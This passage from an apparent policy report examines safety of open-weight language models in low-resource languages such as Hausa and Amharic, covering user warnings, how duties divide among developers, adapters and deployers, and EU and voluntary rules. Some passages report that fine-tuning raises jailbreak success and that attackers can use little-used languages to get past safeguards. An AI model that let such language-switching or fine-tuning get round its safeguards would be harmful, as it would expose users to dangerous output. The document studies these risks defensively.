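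The notice's content matters as much as its language. "Do not start or stop a medicine because of this answer. Show it to a nurse or pharmacist" is better than "This model has not undergone safety evaluation in Tigrinya", which is accurate but doesn't tell the patient what to do. She may have no nurse nearby, so the app should also keep the original English beside the translation. If the translation has "insecticide" where the English has "antibiotic", anyone who reads a little English has a chance of spotting the mistake.

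Users will soon ignore a notice that appears under every answer. It is more likely to work if it appears at the start and then only for high-stakes questions, such as those about medicines, pregnancy, self-harm or legal trouble. The app has to recognise those questions in a language it handles poorly, and it will miss some. A health app can avoid this problem by treating every question as high-stakes.

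Some people never see the screen because a relative or neighbour asks the model on their behalf and passes on the advice. Clinics, community health workers, religious leaders and local radio can reach them. A developer that recruited native speakers for testing already has contacts who know which of these sources people trust, and it should send those sources the plain version of any serious finding when it publishes the card. Where the danger is incitement, local organisations may need the information more than the model's users do.

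Before publishing a notice, the developer should try it on a few speakers of the language who have not worked on the model. The developer can show them a wrong answer, for example about a medicine, with the notice attached and ask what they would do next. If most would still take the medicine, the notice needs rewriting or the app should not answer that question.

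## Dividing responsibility with those who adapt and deploy the model

A developer can write a good safety notice in Hausa, but only the deployer can show it to users, and by then an adapter may have changed the model it describes. Developers usually address this in a few sentences of their terms. In the model card for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025 and documented in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta lists 12 supported languages and says that pre-training included 200. It treats use in languages "beyond those explicitly referenced as supported" as out of scope. However, adapters and deployers, whom Meta calls "developers", may fine-tune the model for other languages if they comply with its licence and use policy. They must ensure that such use is "done in a safe and responsible manner". Meta confirms the permission in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

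Under these terms, a charity may train Llama 4 in Hausa, but it can't later claim that Meta vouched for the model's Hausa. It also has fair notice that it is responsible for the remaining safety work.

The charity doesn't learn from the terms what Meta knows about the other 188 languages, or whether any of them were included in the safety tuning. The terms also don't establish who is responsible for a fault that was already in the model when the charity downloaded it. The patients who will use the service never agreed to this arrangement.

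Meta's terms also place the duty to disclose dangers only on those who use the model. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes binding, requires them to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems. A charity that finds its system giving dangerous advice in Hausa therefore has to tell its patients, but a charity that never tests has no known dangers to disclose. The policy does not require Meta to tell the charity about dangers it has found itself.

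Meta changed its terms for Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August 2026. It chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. Meta no longer lists unsupported languages among the out-of-scope uses in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. It says it has not evaluated the model in every language in the pre-training data, and that developers should do safety testing and tuning for their "specific applications and proposed languages". For someone adapting the model to Hausa, the result is much the same as before, except that Meta now recommends the safety work.

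The list of supported languages is much longer, though. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta lists 137 language varieties, 88 with "strong" support and 49 with "usable" support. Hausa is "usable", and Tigrinya is in neither group. Meta sorted the languages by how closely the model's translations match human ones, counting a score of at least 50 as strong and a score in the 40s as usable. A translation that turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide" would lose very few points. These cutoffs also exclude Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because the scoring penalises their scripts, although Meta says it doesn't consider them unsupported.

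So a language's presence on this list is a poor guide to who should be responsible for safety in that language. Meta warns that translation quality is a poor predictor of how well the model performs as an agent. It describes three stages of safety training but doesn't name the languages they covered, and its model card gives only one overall figure for each safety measure. A developer adapting Muse Glimmer for Hausa has a better idea of how well the model translates than one adapting Llama 4, but no better idea of how safe it is.

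### Who knows what, and who can act

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. His principle is a useful starting point for open-weight models because each party can easily do some things that the others can hardly do at all.

The developer knows which languages its safety tuning included and what its own tests found. Only the developer can change the base model that others adapt, so one repair before release protects the users of every later adaptation. But it can't see what happens to the model after release. Meta says in its FAQ that it has no access to the inputs or outputs of Llama models that other people have downloaded, unless those users share them.

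Those who adapt the model usually know the language or employ people who do. They choose the new training data and can compare the model before and after training. They can fix a fault in Hausa without waiting for the developer's next release, although they may lack the data or computing power to do so well.

The deployer sees which questions people ask and what happens when the model gets them wrong. The deployer can't easily retrain the model, but it can block a topic or switch the service off within an hour, faster than any other party can act.

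Who benefits from an adaptation matters mainly for deciding who should pay to test it. A large developer gains from other people's adaptations even when they are free. Meta, for example, requires any product built on Llama to display "Built with Llama" prominently, so a charity's Hausa health service built on it would advertise Meta's model to everyone who opened it. Such a company can reasonably help pay for testing that the charity is better placed to carry out.

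Calabresi's principle has a weakness here, because the developer affects how much the other parties' precautions cost. If the developer withholds its test prompts, a charity has to write new ones. The developer shouldn't then argue that testing is the charity's job because the charity is closer to the users.

The table divides five tasks on this basis. The party in bold takes the lead.

| Task | Developer | Adapter | Deployer |
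| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | **Tests the base model** in the languages it names or knows people use | **Tests the adapted model** in the new language and in English, before and after training | Tests the questions its own users are likely to ask |
| Repair | **Repairs faults in the base model** and releases a new version | **Repairs faults in the new language** | Blocks the topic or stops the service until a repair is ready |
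| Warn | Tells adapters and deployers what it knows | Adds what its own training changed | **Tells users**, in their language |
| Monitor | Watches its own services and looks for patterns in reports | Collects reports from deployers | **Reviews real conversations**, with users' consent |
| Report back | **Answers reports and alerts others who use the model** | Sends faults in the base model to the developer | Reports faults to both |

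Two tasks have two leads because the model exists in an original and an adapted form. The developer cannot test an adaptation before it exists, and the adapter should not have to discover faults that the developer could have found in the original. An organisation that both adapts and deploys the model takes on the responsibilities in both columns. If an adapter or deployer can't do its part, the work passes to whoever can do it or pay for it, which will often be the developer or a public funder.

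### What further training does to safety

The adapter's test has to cover English as well as the new language, because further training can weaken the model's existing safety behaviour. The experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan described earlier found this with harmless data in new languages, including synthetic ones, so the effect doesn't depend on hostile or culturally sensitive text. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues suggests that learning a new language may interfere with the safety constraints the model learned before, but it gives no figure for the loss.

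Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety even when the data has nothing to do with a new language. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after both were trained on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and computer code. The increase was larger when the training data included some harmful examples. The paper treats the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

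Results for models built for particular regions are worrying but harder to interpret. *IndoSafety* (2025) found that the least safe model it compared was Sailor2, which its makers built for South-East Asian languages by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further. Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of one set of prompts and 32–40% of another. The original Qwen model may have been just as unsafe in Indonesian, so these rates don't show that the further training made the model less safe. Finding out would require giving both models the same prompts.

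As the sycophancy results for Sarvam-M showed, work on one group of languages can also leave speakers of others badly served.

There is enough evidence to say that further training can weaken safety, but not enough to predict by how much for a particular model and language. Anyone who adapts a model therefore has to measure the change in their own version.

It should give both versions of the model the same prompts and count those on which the answer changed. If $b$ prompts had safe answers before training and unsafe ones afterwards, $c$ prompts changed in the opposite direction, and the test has $n$ prompts, the change in the unsafe-response rate is

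$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Suppose that, after training, the model's responses to 14 of 200 English prompts changed from safe to unsafe, and its responses to four changed from unsafe to safe. The rate of unsafe responses has risen by five percentage points. If the training had made no difference, each of those 18 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to four would occur only about 3% of the time. The adapter should take the result seriously, even though the increase may sound small.

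A rise in the unsafe-response rate in the new language may have a different cause. The model may have had very little safety behaviour to lose, and its poor grasp of the language may have hidden this. The invented results below are for an adapter that greatly improved a model's Hausa.

| 200 harmful prompts in each language | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers in English | 4 | 5 |
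| Unsafe answers in Hausa | 10 | 44 |
| Unintelligible answers in Hausa | 150 | 10 |
| Unsafe share of intelligible Hausa answers | 10 of 50 (20%) | 44 of 190 (23%) |

The model now gives more than four times as many unsafe answers in Hausa, but the share of understandable answers that are unsafe has hardly changed. Its English answers are also about as safe as before. This adapter has probably made the model fluent enough in Hausa for the lack of safety tuning in that language to matter, rather than damaging the safety tuning the model already had. If the English figure had risen from four to 30, the better explanation would be that the model had forgotten its safety tuning.

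If a model lost its safety behaviour during adaptation, whoever adapted it can go back to the original weights and train more cautiously. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes one way to do so. The method repeatedly estimates how risky the model is becoming during training and uses the estimate to limit how the parameters change. It preserved safety in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters while keeping their performance on the new task competitive.

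The estimate can come from another model that judges risk, or from a predictor that uses the trained model's internal activity before it answers. Either may fail in Hausa. The judging model may be weak in the language, and Oppong and colleagues found that very little of the internal signal separating harmful from harmless English prompts reappeared in Hausa. Whoever adapts the model would need to test the chosen method on Hausa prompts before relying on it.

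If the model never had safety behaviour in the language, cautious training cannot preserve it, and whoever adapts the model has to add safe examples. *IndoSafety* trained Sailor2 on safe answers in formal Indonesian, and the share of unsafe answers fell in every area of risk. Safety improved similarly in Javanese and Sundanese, with only a slight loss on other tasks. But Qin and colleagues' repair of Qwen3-8B, which used no Indonesian, barely helped in Javanese. Transfer between closely related languages seems more promising than transfer from whichever languages happen to have data.

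What adapters disclose about safety varies widely. In their Hausa experiment, Lemofouet and colleagues published refusal, over-refusal and quality scores for the original model and four tuned versions, so deployers can see what each round of training changed. AI Singapore, which adapted Llama and Gemma models for South-East Asian languages under the name SEA-LION, warned in the model cards for the third generation that the models had not been aligned for safety and told developers to do their own safety tuning. The warning is commendably frank, but it leaves that tuning to developers who may know less about the models than AI Singapore does.

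### What the developer should hand over

Adapters can do their part properly only if the developer gives them the means. The developer already has most of what they need.

| Item | What it should contain | How the adapter would use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test sets | Harmful and harmless prompts in every language tested, with the judge and settings | To compare the model before and after training |
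| Safety data | Examples of safe answers, with their languages and origin | To mix into its own training |
| Tuning recipe | The order, amount and settings of each stage | To avoid undoing a stage, or to repeat it afterwards |
| Guard models | Languages and harms covered, with accuracy in each language | To decide whether it needs another guard |
| Known failures | Faults by language and severity | To check for them first |
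| Reporting channel | A private address, a responsible team and a promised response time | To report faults and get answers |
| Version notices | What changed, in which languages, and how urgent the change is | To decide whether to start again from the new version |

The **test sets** should include the judge because different judges can give different results for the same answers. Azime and colleagues found that a standard classifier counted few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of their ten African languages. Their own classifier counted more, perhaps partly because it could read longer answers in full. If a team adapting the model used different judges before and after training, it might mistake the difference between judges for an effect of training.

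Those who adapt the model can also find some material in published research. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes with harmless training data and translated adversarial prompts in all the languages it studied, released partly so that others could test models more rigorously before deployment.

Developers may be reluctant to release safety data because it is expensive to produce and can reveal how they handle dangerous requests. They can leave out the most sensitive categories, such as weapons, and still give adapters a lot of useful data. A small dataset may also be enough. In work on Hindi that Lemofouet and colleagues review, 40,000 carefully filtered examples aligned a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The data also needn't be specific to one model. *How I Aligned Your Model* used the same template-based safety training on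 models from two developers.

With the original weights and a tuning recipe, an adapter may be able to restore safety without much new data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method that identifies which layers of a safety-tuned model carry its safety behaviour and transplants them into a model specialised in a low-resource language. The method needs no further training and improved results on a multilingual safety test. A developer that has already located those layers could publish which ones they are so that adapters don't have to find them themselves.

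Guard models need particular care, because an adapter may assume that the developer's guard works in the new language. PolyGuard, one of the broader ones, covers 17 languages, but not Hausa. Other guards cover only one region, but cover it thoroughly. SEALGuard covers nine South-East Asian languages and blocked or caught attacks 48% more successfully than Llama Guard, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. LionGuard 2 handles the mixture of languages people use in Singapore. In its developers' tests, adding carelessly translated training data made it worse.

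Building a new guard for Hausa may take less data than these projects suggest. CultureGuard used 386,000 examples in nine languages, but ConsistentGuard used only 1,000 and still outperformed larger classifiers. An adapter could also translate each Hausa answer into English and check the translation. In one study in the review, this method detected toxic language better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. Relying on translation is much riskier for medical advice because of the translation errors described earlier.

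Even an excellent guard usually screens only for content such as abuse, incitement and instructions for crimes. A polite answer that wrongly tells a sick woman to stay at home contains none of these, so a health charity can't rely on a guard to check its medical advice.

The developer should also say whether its safety results depended on a guard. Meta tested Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3, so its results describe the combination. Meta says it tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filter prompts and answers, but its list of released files contains no guard model. A charity that downloads only those files may be running a less safe system than the one Meta tested.

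A reporting channel has to suit the people who will use it. Meta's use policy for Llama 3 lists separate addresses for problems with the model, risky output and security bugs. The first is a public page on GitHub, a site for programmers, where a nurse should not post a patient's conversation. For Muse Glimmer, Meta asks people to use its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A private form that accepts reports in Hausa would be much better, and the speakers who helped with red-teaming could read them.

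Open-weight developers have to rely on version notices because they can't replace other people's copies. Meta found a fault in the template that formats instructions for the compressed copies of Muse Glimmer, corrected it and asked earlier users to download the files again. The request is on the download page, so people who never return there will miss it. A mailing list would reach more of them. The notice should also name the languages affected, so that someone adapting the model for Hausa doesn't have to retest everything after each minor change.

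### A dangerous answer in a Hausa health service

Suppose a charity in Kano trains an open-weight model to answer questions about pregnancy in Hausa and runs the service itself, making it both adapter and deployer. It has good reason to train the model, since models can be almost useless in Hausa without further training. In the Hausa experiment by Lemofouet and colleagues, the untuned Qwen model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

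A woman who is eight months pregnant writes to the model that she has a severe headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, which can kill her and the baby, so she should go to a hospital at once. The model responds in excellent Hausa that she should rest, drink water and mention it at her next appointment, so she waits two days and nearly dies.

The charity should first find out where the answer came from. It can put her question to the original model and the trained one several times each and compare the answers.

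| Original model in Hausa | Trained model in Hausa | Likely source of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the same dangerous advice | Gives the dangerous advice | The original model had the fault, and the charity's training left it there |
| Sends her to a hospital | Gives the dangerous advice | The charity's training introduced the fault |
| Produces nonsense | Gives the dangerous advice fluently | The training added fluency without enough medical knowledge |

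This shows the charity who contributed to the harm, but not who was at fault, because a party can contribute while acting reasonably. Fault depends on what each party knew and did, and it differs considerably across three versions of the story.

The developer's own test had found that the model overlooked danger signs in pregnancy when asked in Hausa, but the developer didn't disclose this and published only an average across languages. It doesn't list Hausa as supported, and its terms make adapters responsible for safety in unlisted languages. The charity asked midwives to write 100 questions, including one about headaches, which the model answered correctly.

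Most of the fault is the developer's. It knew about a specific and severe danger and could have disclosed it in one sentence, and the charity would then have concentrated its testing on questions about that danger. The charity made a smaller mistake by not repeating the questions on which a life might depend. If the model gives the dangerous answer one time in five, asking once will miss it 80% of the time, while asking ten times will miss it only about 11%.

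**The charity was careless with a model that had been safe.** The developer said plainly that it had done no safety work in Hausa, and it supplied test prompts and instructions for comparing the model before and after training. The original model told the woman to go to a hospital. The charity then trained it on machine-translated leaflets that no Hausa speaker had read, one of which advised rest for headaches. It skipped the comparison because a donor wanted the service open by the end of the month.

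Here the charity bears most of the fault, and the donor may share some of it. The developer did what it reasonably could. The terms on language are identical to those in the story about the withheld result, but the fair division of blame is nearly the opposite, so a clause like the one for Llama 4 can't determine who is responsible by itself.

**Both parties prepared well but responded badly.** The developer disclosed what it knew, and the charity tested thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Three months after the launch, a midwife notices a conversation in which the model gave the dangerous advice. The charity reports this to the developer and keeps the service running while it waits. The developer never replies. Six weeks later, the pregnant woman asks the model about her headache.

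Neither the charity nor the developer was clearly at fault before the midwife's report. Afterwards, the charity could have made the service answer any question about headaches in pregnancy with a fixed message, written by a midwife, telling the woman to go to a hospital. That would have taken an afternoon, so the charity bears most of the fault for what happened to her. The developer's silence matters mainly because it may have left users of other services at risk. If two more organisations have built Hausa services on the same model, the developer may be the only one that knows about all three, and it should have alerted the other two.

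Expressing these judgements as percentages would be a mistake, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. The charity's failure is no smaller if the developer behaved worse. Compensation does have to be divided, and a court would do this under its own rules, including any on when an adapter legally counts as the model's provider. The woman is not at fault in any of the stories, because she asked a maternal-health service about her pregnancy and believed the answer.

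### When each party relies on another

Safety testing may most often be missed without anyone doing anything unusual. The developer writes in the model card that adapters should test their own languages. An adapter improves the model's Hausa and advises deployers to do their own safety work. A charity deploys the model, assuming that two teams of engineers must have checked something so basic. Each leaves the testing to someone else, so nobody asks the model any questions about pregnancy.

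Involving more parties should make the model safer if they carry out separate checks, but it can make the model less safe if each relies on the others. If the developer, the adapter and the deployer each run an independent test that catches half of the dangerous faults, only one fault in eight gets past all three. If they all use the same public set of prompts, they will probably miss the same faults, and about half will get through. The developer and the adapter should therefore hand over what they tested as well as the results, so that the deployer can test something else.

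A written record of the five tasks would prevent much of the confusion. For each task and language, it would list who did the work, when, and on which version of the model. A blank entry would mean nobody had done it. The charity could then see that the row for medical questions in Hausa was empty.

The parties also need a rule for when to rely on each other's checks, and a sensible one is to do so only after seeing the result and confirming that it applies to the model in use. A developer's Hausa test is no longer sufficient once an adapter trains the model further, and an adapter's mathematics test is not useful evidence of how the model answers questions about pregnancy. If a wrong answer could kill somebody, the deployer should not launch the service until every relevant entry is filled in.

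That puts a heavy burden on the last party in the chain, which is often the poorest. A contract can add to the burden, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 does by making the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model. A large company can bring in lawyers and testers to handle such a clause, while a charity with six employees just accepts it. If a developer knows that the charity can't do the work, passing on the responsibility doesn't protect anyone. The developer should help with the test, find someone else who can, or advise the charity not to use the model for medical questions.

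If a developer sells a Hausa medical assistant, deployers should be able to trust it as a clinic trusts a thermometer. Some deployers will expect the same of any model from a company with thousands of engineers, but a general-purpose model is closer to a raw material, and its developer can't foresee every product that people will make from it. Suppliers of raw materials still normally provide a specification, because without one the buyer can't tell what to check.

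### When nobody stands between the model and the user

Meta designed Muse Glimmer so that people could download the weights and run them at home. In the model card, Meta strongly recommends deploying the model as part of a larger system with extra safeguards "as required or appropriate", but the same page gives commands for chatting with the model directly on a computer, without such a system. The page recorded 136,783 downloads of the compressed files in a month. That figure doesn't measure how many people use the model or in which languages, but it would be surprising if everyone who downloaded the files had built the recommended safeguards.

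In this case the user takes on the deployer's tasks without knowing what a deployer would know. A Hausa-speaking student in Niamey can decide what to ask and stop using the model if it goes wrong, but she can't be expected to run a safety test before asking about her own symptoms. If she also uses the model to answer questions for relatives who don't own a computer, she is running a very small service, and they depend on her judgement.

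The developer has to give most of the warnings, because no one else is available to do it. It can train fixed warnings into the model, as described earlier, and show a short notice whenever its own starter software opens. Companies that make popular programs for running models at home can also help, because they control the window in which the answer appears, even though they don't choose the model or see the conversations. Their programs could read the developer's language table and show the student a notice in Hausa the first time she writes in that language.

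The standard download could include a guard model, switched on by default. The student could still turn it off, but most people leave default settings alone, and a guard that worked in Hausa would protect some of them from answers they don't want.

Nobody can take over monitoring when people run a model at home, and it would be wrong to try. Many of them do so because they don't want a company to read their questions about pregnancy, religion or politics. A developer that built secret reporting into the weights or the software would betray them. The developer can only make voluntary reporting easy, for example by adding a button that shows users exactly what they are about to send.

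When people run a model at home, there is no deployer to monitor it or switch it off, and a fault may go unnoticed for years. A developer that promotes its model for home use therefore has more reason to test before release than one whose models mostly reach people through hospitals or companies. If the developer also lists Hausa as "usable", it should expect some home users to ask medical questions in Hausa and test how the model answers them.

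## What laws and voluntary commitments require

A developer can release an open-weight model that writes fluent Amharic, never test its safety in that language, and usually break none of the four sets of rules that come closest to covering the problem. These are a voluntary pledge that AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026, two European Union laws (the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive), and a California law on the most powerful models.

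| Instrument | Does it reach open-weight developers? | What does it ask for by language? | Who can enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Delhi commitments | Only those that signed | Tests of the model's abilities in some languages | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but most free and open-source models have fewer duties | A public description of the languages in the training data, but no safety results | The European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
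| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if they supply the model commercially | Nothing specific | Injured people, in national courts, for products released after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above a very high computing threshold | A list of supported languages | The state's attorney general |

### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at an international AI summit. Participating companies promised to study how people use AI and to test it in more languages. The second commitment is to "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", as quoted in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a form on which AI companies describe their safety practices. Under the same commitment, they are also to work with local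 organisations on tests for under-represented languages.

In this wording, "capabilities" need not include safety, so a company could keep the promise by testing how well its model translates. Meta, which signed, arguably satisfied the commitment in August by publishing translation results for Muse Glimmer in well over 100 language varieties, though it included no safety results by language.

The text doesn't specify which languages belong in the subset either. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that companies promised to evaluate a subset of under-represented languages. But the wording the OECD quotes mentions under-represented languages only in the promise to work with local organisations, so a company could choose French and German for its own tests.

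Companies can also choose which tools and benchmarks to use and which AI systems to test first, according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*. A company with both a paid chat service and an open-weight model could therefore test only the chat service.

*India’s AI Trajectory* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the fullest list of signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian organisations (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Google, Meta, OpenAI, Cohere and Sarvam all release open-weight models. Sarvam built Sarvam-M by further training a Mistral model, so the commitments cover at least one developer that adapts another company's model.

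Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are missing from that list and from the shorter ones in the press. The lists may be incomplete, so this doesn't prove that they refused to sign. In the transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw calls twelve leaders to the stage, but The Asia Group names only eleven organisations. Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote at the summit, as Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. If the three companies didn't sign, the commitments don't cover some of the open-weight models that people are most likely to adapt for other languages.

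Companies have promised to publish statistics on AI use by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. Their other promise, on testing in different languages, has no publication deadline, so they could test 20 languages and keep every result private without breaking it.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's form, which is part of a process that the G7 countries began in 2023. The form's second question covers how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, and lists 17 named practices to tick. One is multilingual and cross-cultural evaluation, with a blank space marked "please specify". A company could fill that space with unsafe-response rates in 30 languages or just write "Hindi and Spanish", and the form would accept either. Application developers and deployers can also complete the form, so a developer that adapted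 a model for Amharic could report its tests there.

There is little sign yet that the promise has produced safety results. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several signatories, cited the commitments in July as evidence of the gap in testing but reported no signatory's results under them. The Asia Group mentions that Anthropic is working on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian partners, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Cohere launched its Tiny Aya models around the time of the summit with safety results for ten languages, which is more than the commitments ask for.

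The Forum's advice is much more demanding than the commitments. The Forum recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by testing method, along with how often graders disagreed. It also proposes tiers of coverage, with full tests in high-priority languages and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. The advice concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but a developer could report results on medical advice or self-harm in the same way. The promise the signatories made in New Delhi would be much stronger if they applied this advice to all their safety tests.

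Civil-society groups welcomed the commitments with reservations. Bhatia and colleagues call them the first of their kind and credit years of research and advocacy for them, but warn that they could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They want companies to publish results and let independent researchers test models without legal threats. Open weights partly meet the request for independent testing, although a licence may still restrict what researchers do with the model.

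Others assessed the commitments as a step towards law. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped for binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control. For now the commitments are not binding, and a company that breaks them risks some embarrassment in Geneva.

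### What the EU AI Act asks of open-weight developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and whether or not it charges. The Act calls that developer the model's provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it would normally treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations. A common estimate of the training operations is

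$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the smallest Llama 3.1, comes to $7.2 \times 10^{23}$, well above the line. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens comes to $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, so a university lab that trains one may have no duties under these rules at all.

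Article 53 of the Act gives providers four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of the model's evaluation.
2. Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Llama 4's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and under the Commission's guidelines a limit of this kind disqualifies a licence. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit, so Meta should qualify for the exemption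 with that model if it has also published the required information.

The Act excuses open-source developers from documenting a model's safety tuning and their private tests, even though outsiders can't learn about either from the published weights. The rationale for the exemption is that open models are already transparent.

Even developers that don't qualify for the exemption have no explicit duty to report safety by language. Two annexes to the Act list what the documentation must contain, such as the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the origin of its training data, but neither requires developers to document language coverage. A developer that never tested its model in Amharic can therefore have complete documentation without any Amharic results.

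Article 53 does give a company building on the model one promising argument, because the information the company receives must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If a model writes Amharic well but had no safety tuning in that language, the missing tuning looks like a limitation a health company would need to know about. The text doesn't settle whether a developer must mention a weakness it never looked for, and a developer could reply that its documentation contains everything the annex lists.

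The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes slightly closer. Its documentation form gives language, along with subject area and geography, as an example of what to describe about the scope of the training data. The form doesn't ask for safety results in each language, and it doesn't apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption. Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while Meta said it would not. The published lists suggest roughly the reverse for New Delhi.

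The EU AI Act requires even developers of open-source models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template for it has an entry for the linguistic characteristics of the training data. For nearly every open-weight model on the EU market, this is the Act's only requirement that covers language. Listing Amharic there would show that the model may have learned to write the language, but not that anyone had made the model safe in Amharic.

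### Models with systemic risk

The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the presumption can cover open-weight models.

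Providers must test these models, including adversarially, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. None of these duties mentions language, but testing only in English would be hard to defend. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever language works, including one that few people use with the model. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary ability.

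This helps Amharic speakers less than it might seem to, because a provider could test whether Amharic requests get past the model's safeguards on weapons without checking what the model tells a mother about her baby's fever. Bad advice to individual patients could count as a systemic risk if it threatened public health on a large scale, but that would be hard to show for a language with few speakers in the EU.

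### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents and further information, and can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission can order a provider to comply, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

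An order to withdraw an open-weight model would stop the provider from distributing it but would not remove copies people have already downloaded. The power to demand information is probably more useful for these models. A company that has built a product on a model can also complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the rules. A health company could do this if it never received adequate information about the model.

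### When an adapter becomes a provider

Someone who trains an open-weight model further may become the legal provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Suppose a company in Rome trains this model on 1 billion tokens of Amharic, a large collection for the language. By the same estimate, the training takes $6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 4.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which is about 1/15,000 of the original training and 1/5,000 of the threshold.

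If the company can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of $10^{23}$ for ordinary models. The company would still be nearly 700 times below that threshold. Hardly anyone who adapts a model for a single language will become a provider under this test, however much the training changes the model's behaviour. Further training on a small amount of harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as the earlier evidence shows, so the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much adapting a model has changed its safety.

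An adapter that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, including any new training data, and not how the original developer tuned the model. This is sensible, because the adapter can't know how that was done, but it means nobody has to explain the original gap in Amharic if the original developer qualifies for the open-source exemption.

An adapter below the line can still have duties under other parts of the Act. If the company in Rome puts its model into an app, it becomes the provider of an AI system, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems based on their purpose. The strictest rules apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, which can include some medical software. So selling a health app will affect the company's duties much more than having taught the model Amharic.

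### Who pays when a dangerous answer injures someone

The EU Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new version expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it doesn't specify what developers must test or disclose. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to put it into national law.

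A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. Listing Amharic as supported could therefore count against a developer whose model gives dangerous advice in it. Leaving Amharic off the list of supported languages would help the developer's case, but less if it was obvious that people would use the model in Amharic.

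The directive's preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning does not automatically protect the manufacturer. A model card's statement that the model was "not tested in Amharic" might lower what a professional buyer can expect, but it would be a weak defence against a patient who never saw it. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A licence that makes adapters responsible for unlisted languages may settle which of the two companies pays, but it doesn't remove the patient's claim.

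Under the directive, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person presents a plausible case, and it can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. For example, a court could order a developer that found dangerous Amharic answers before release, but published only an average, to hand over the full results.

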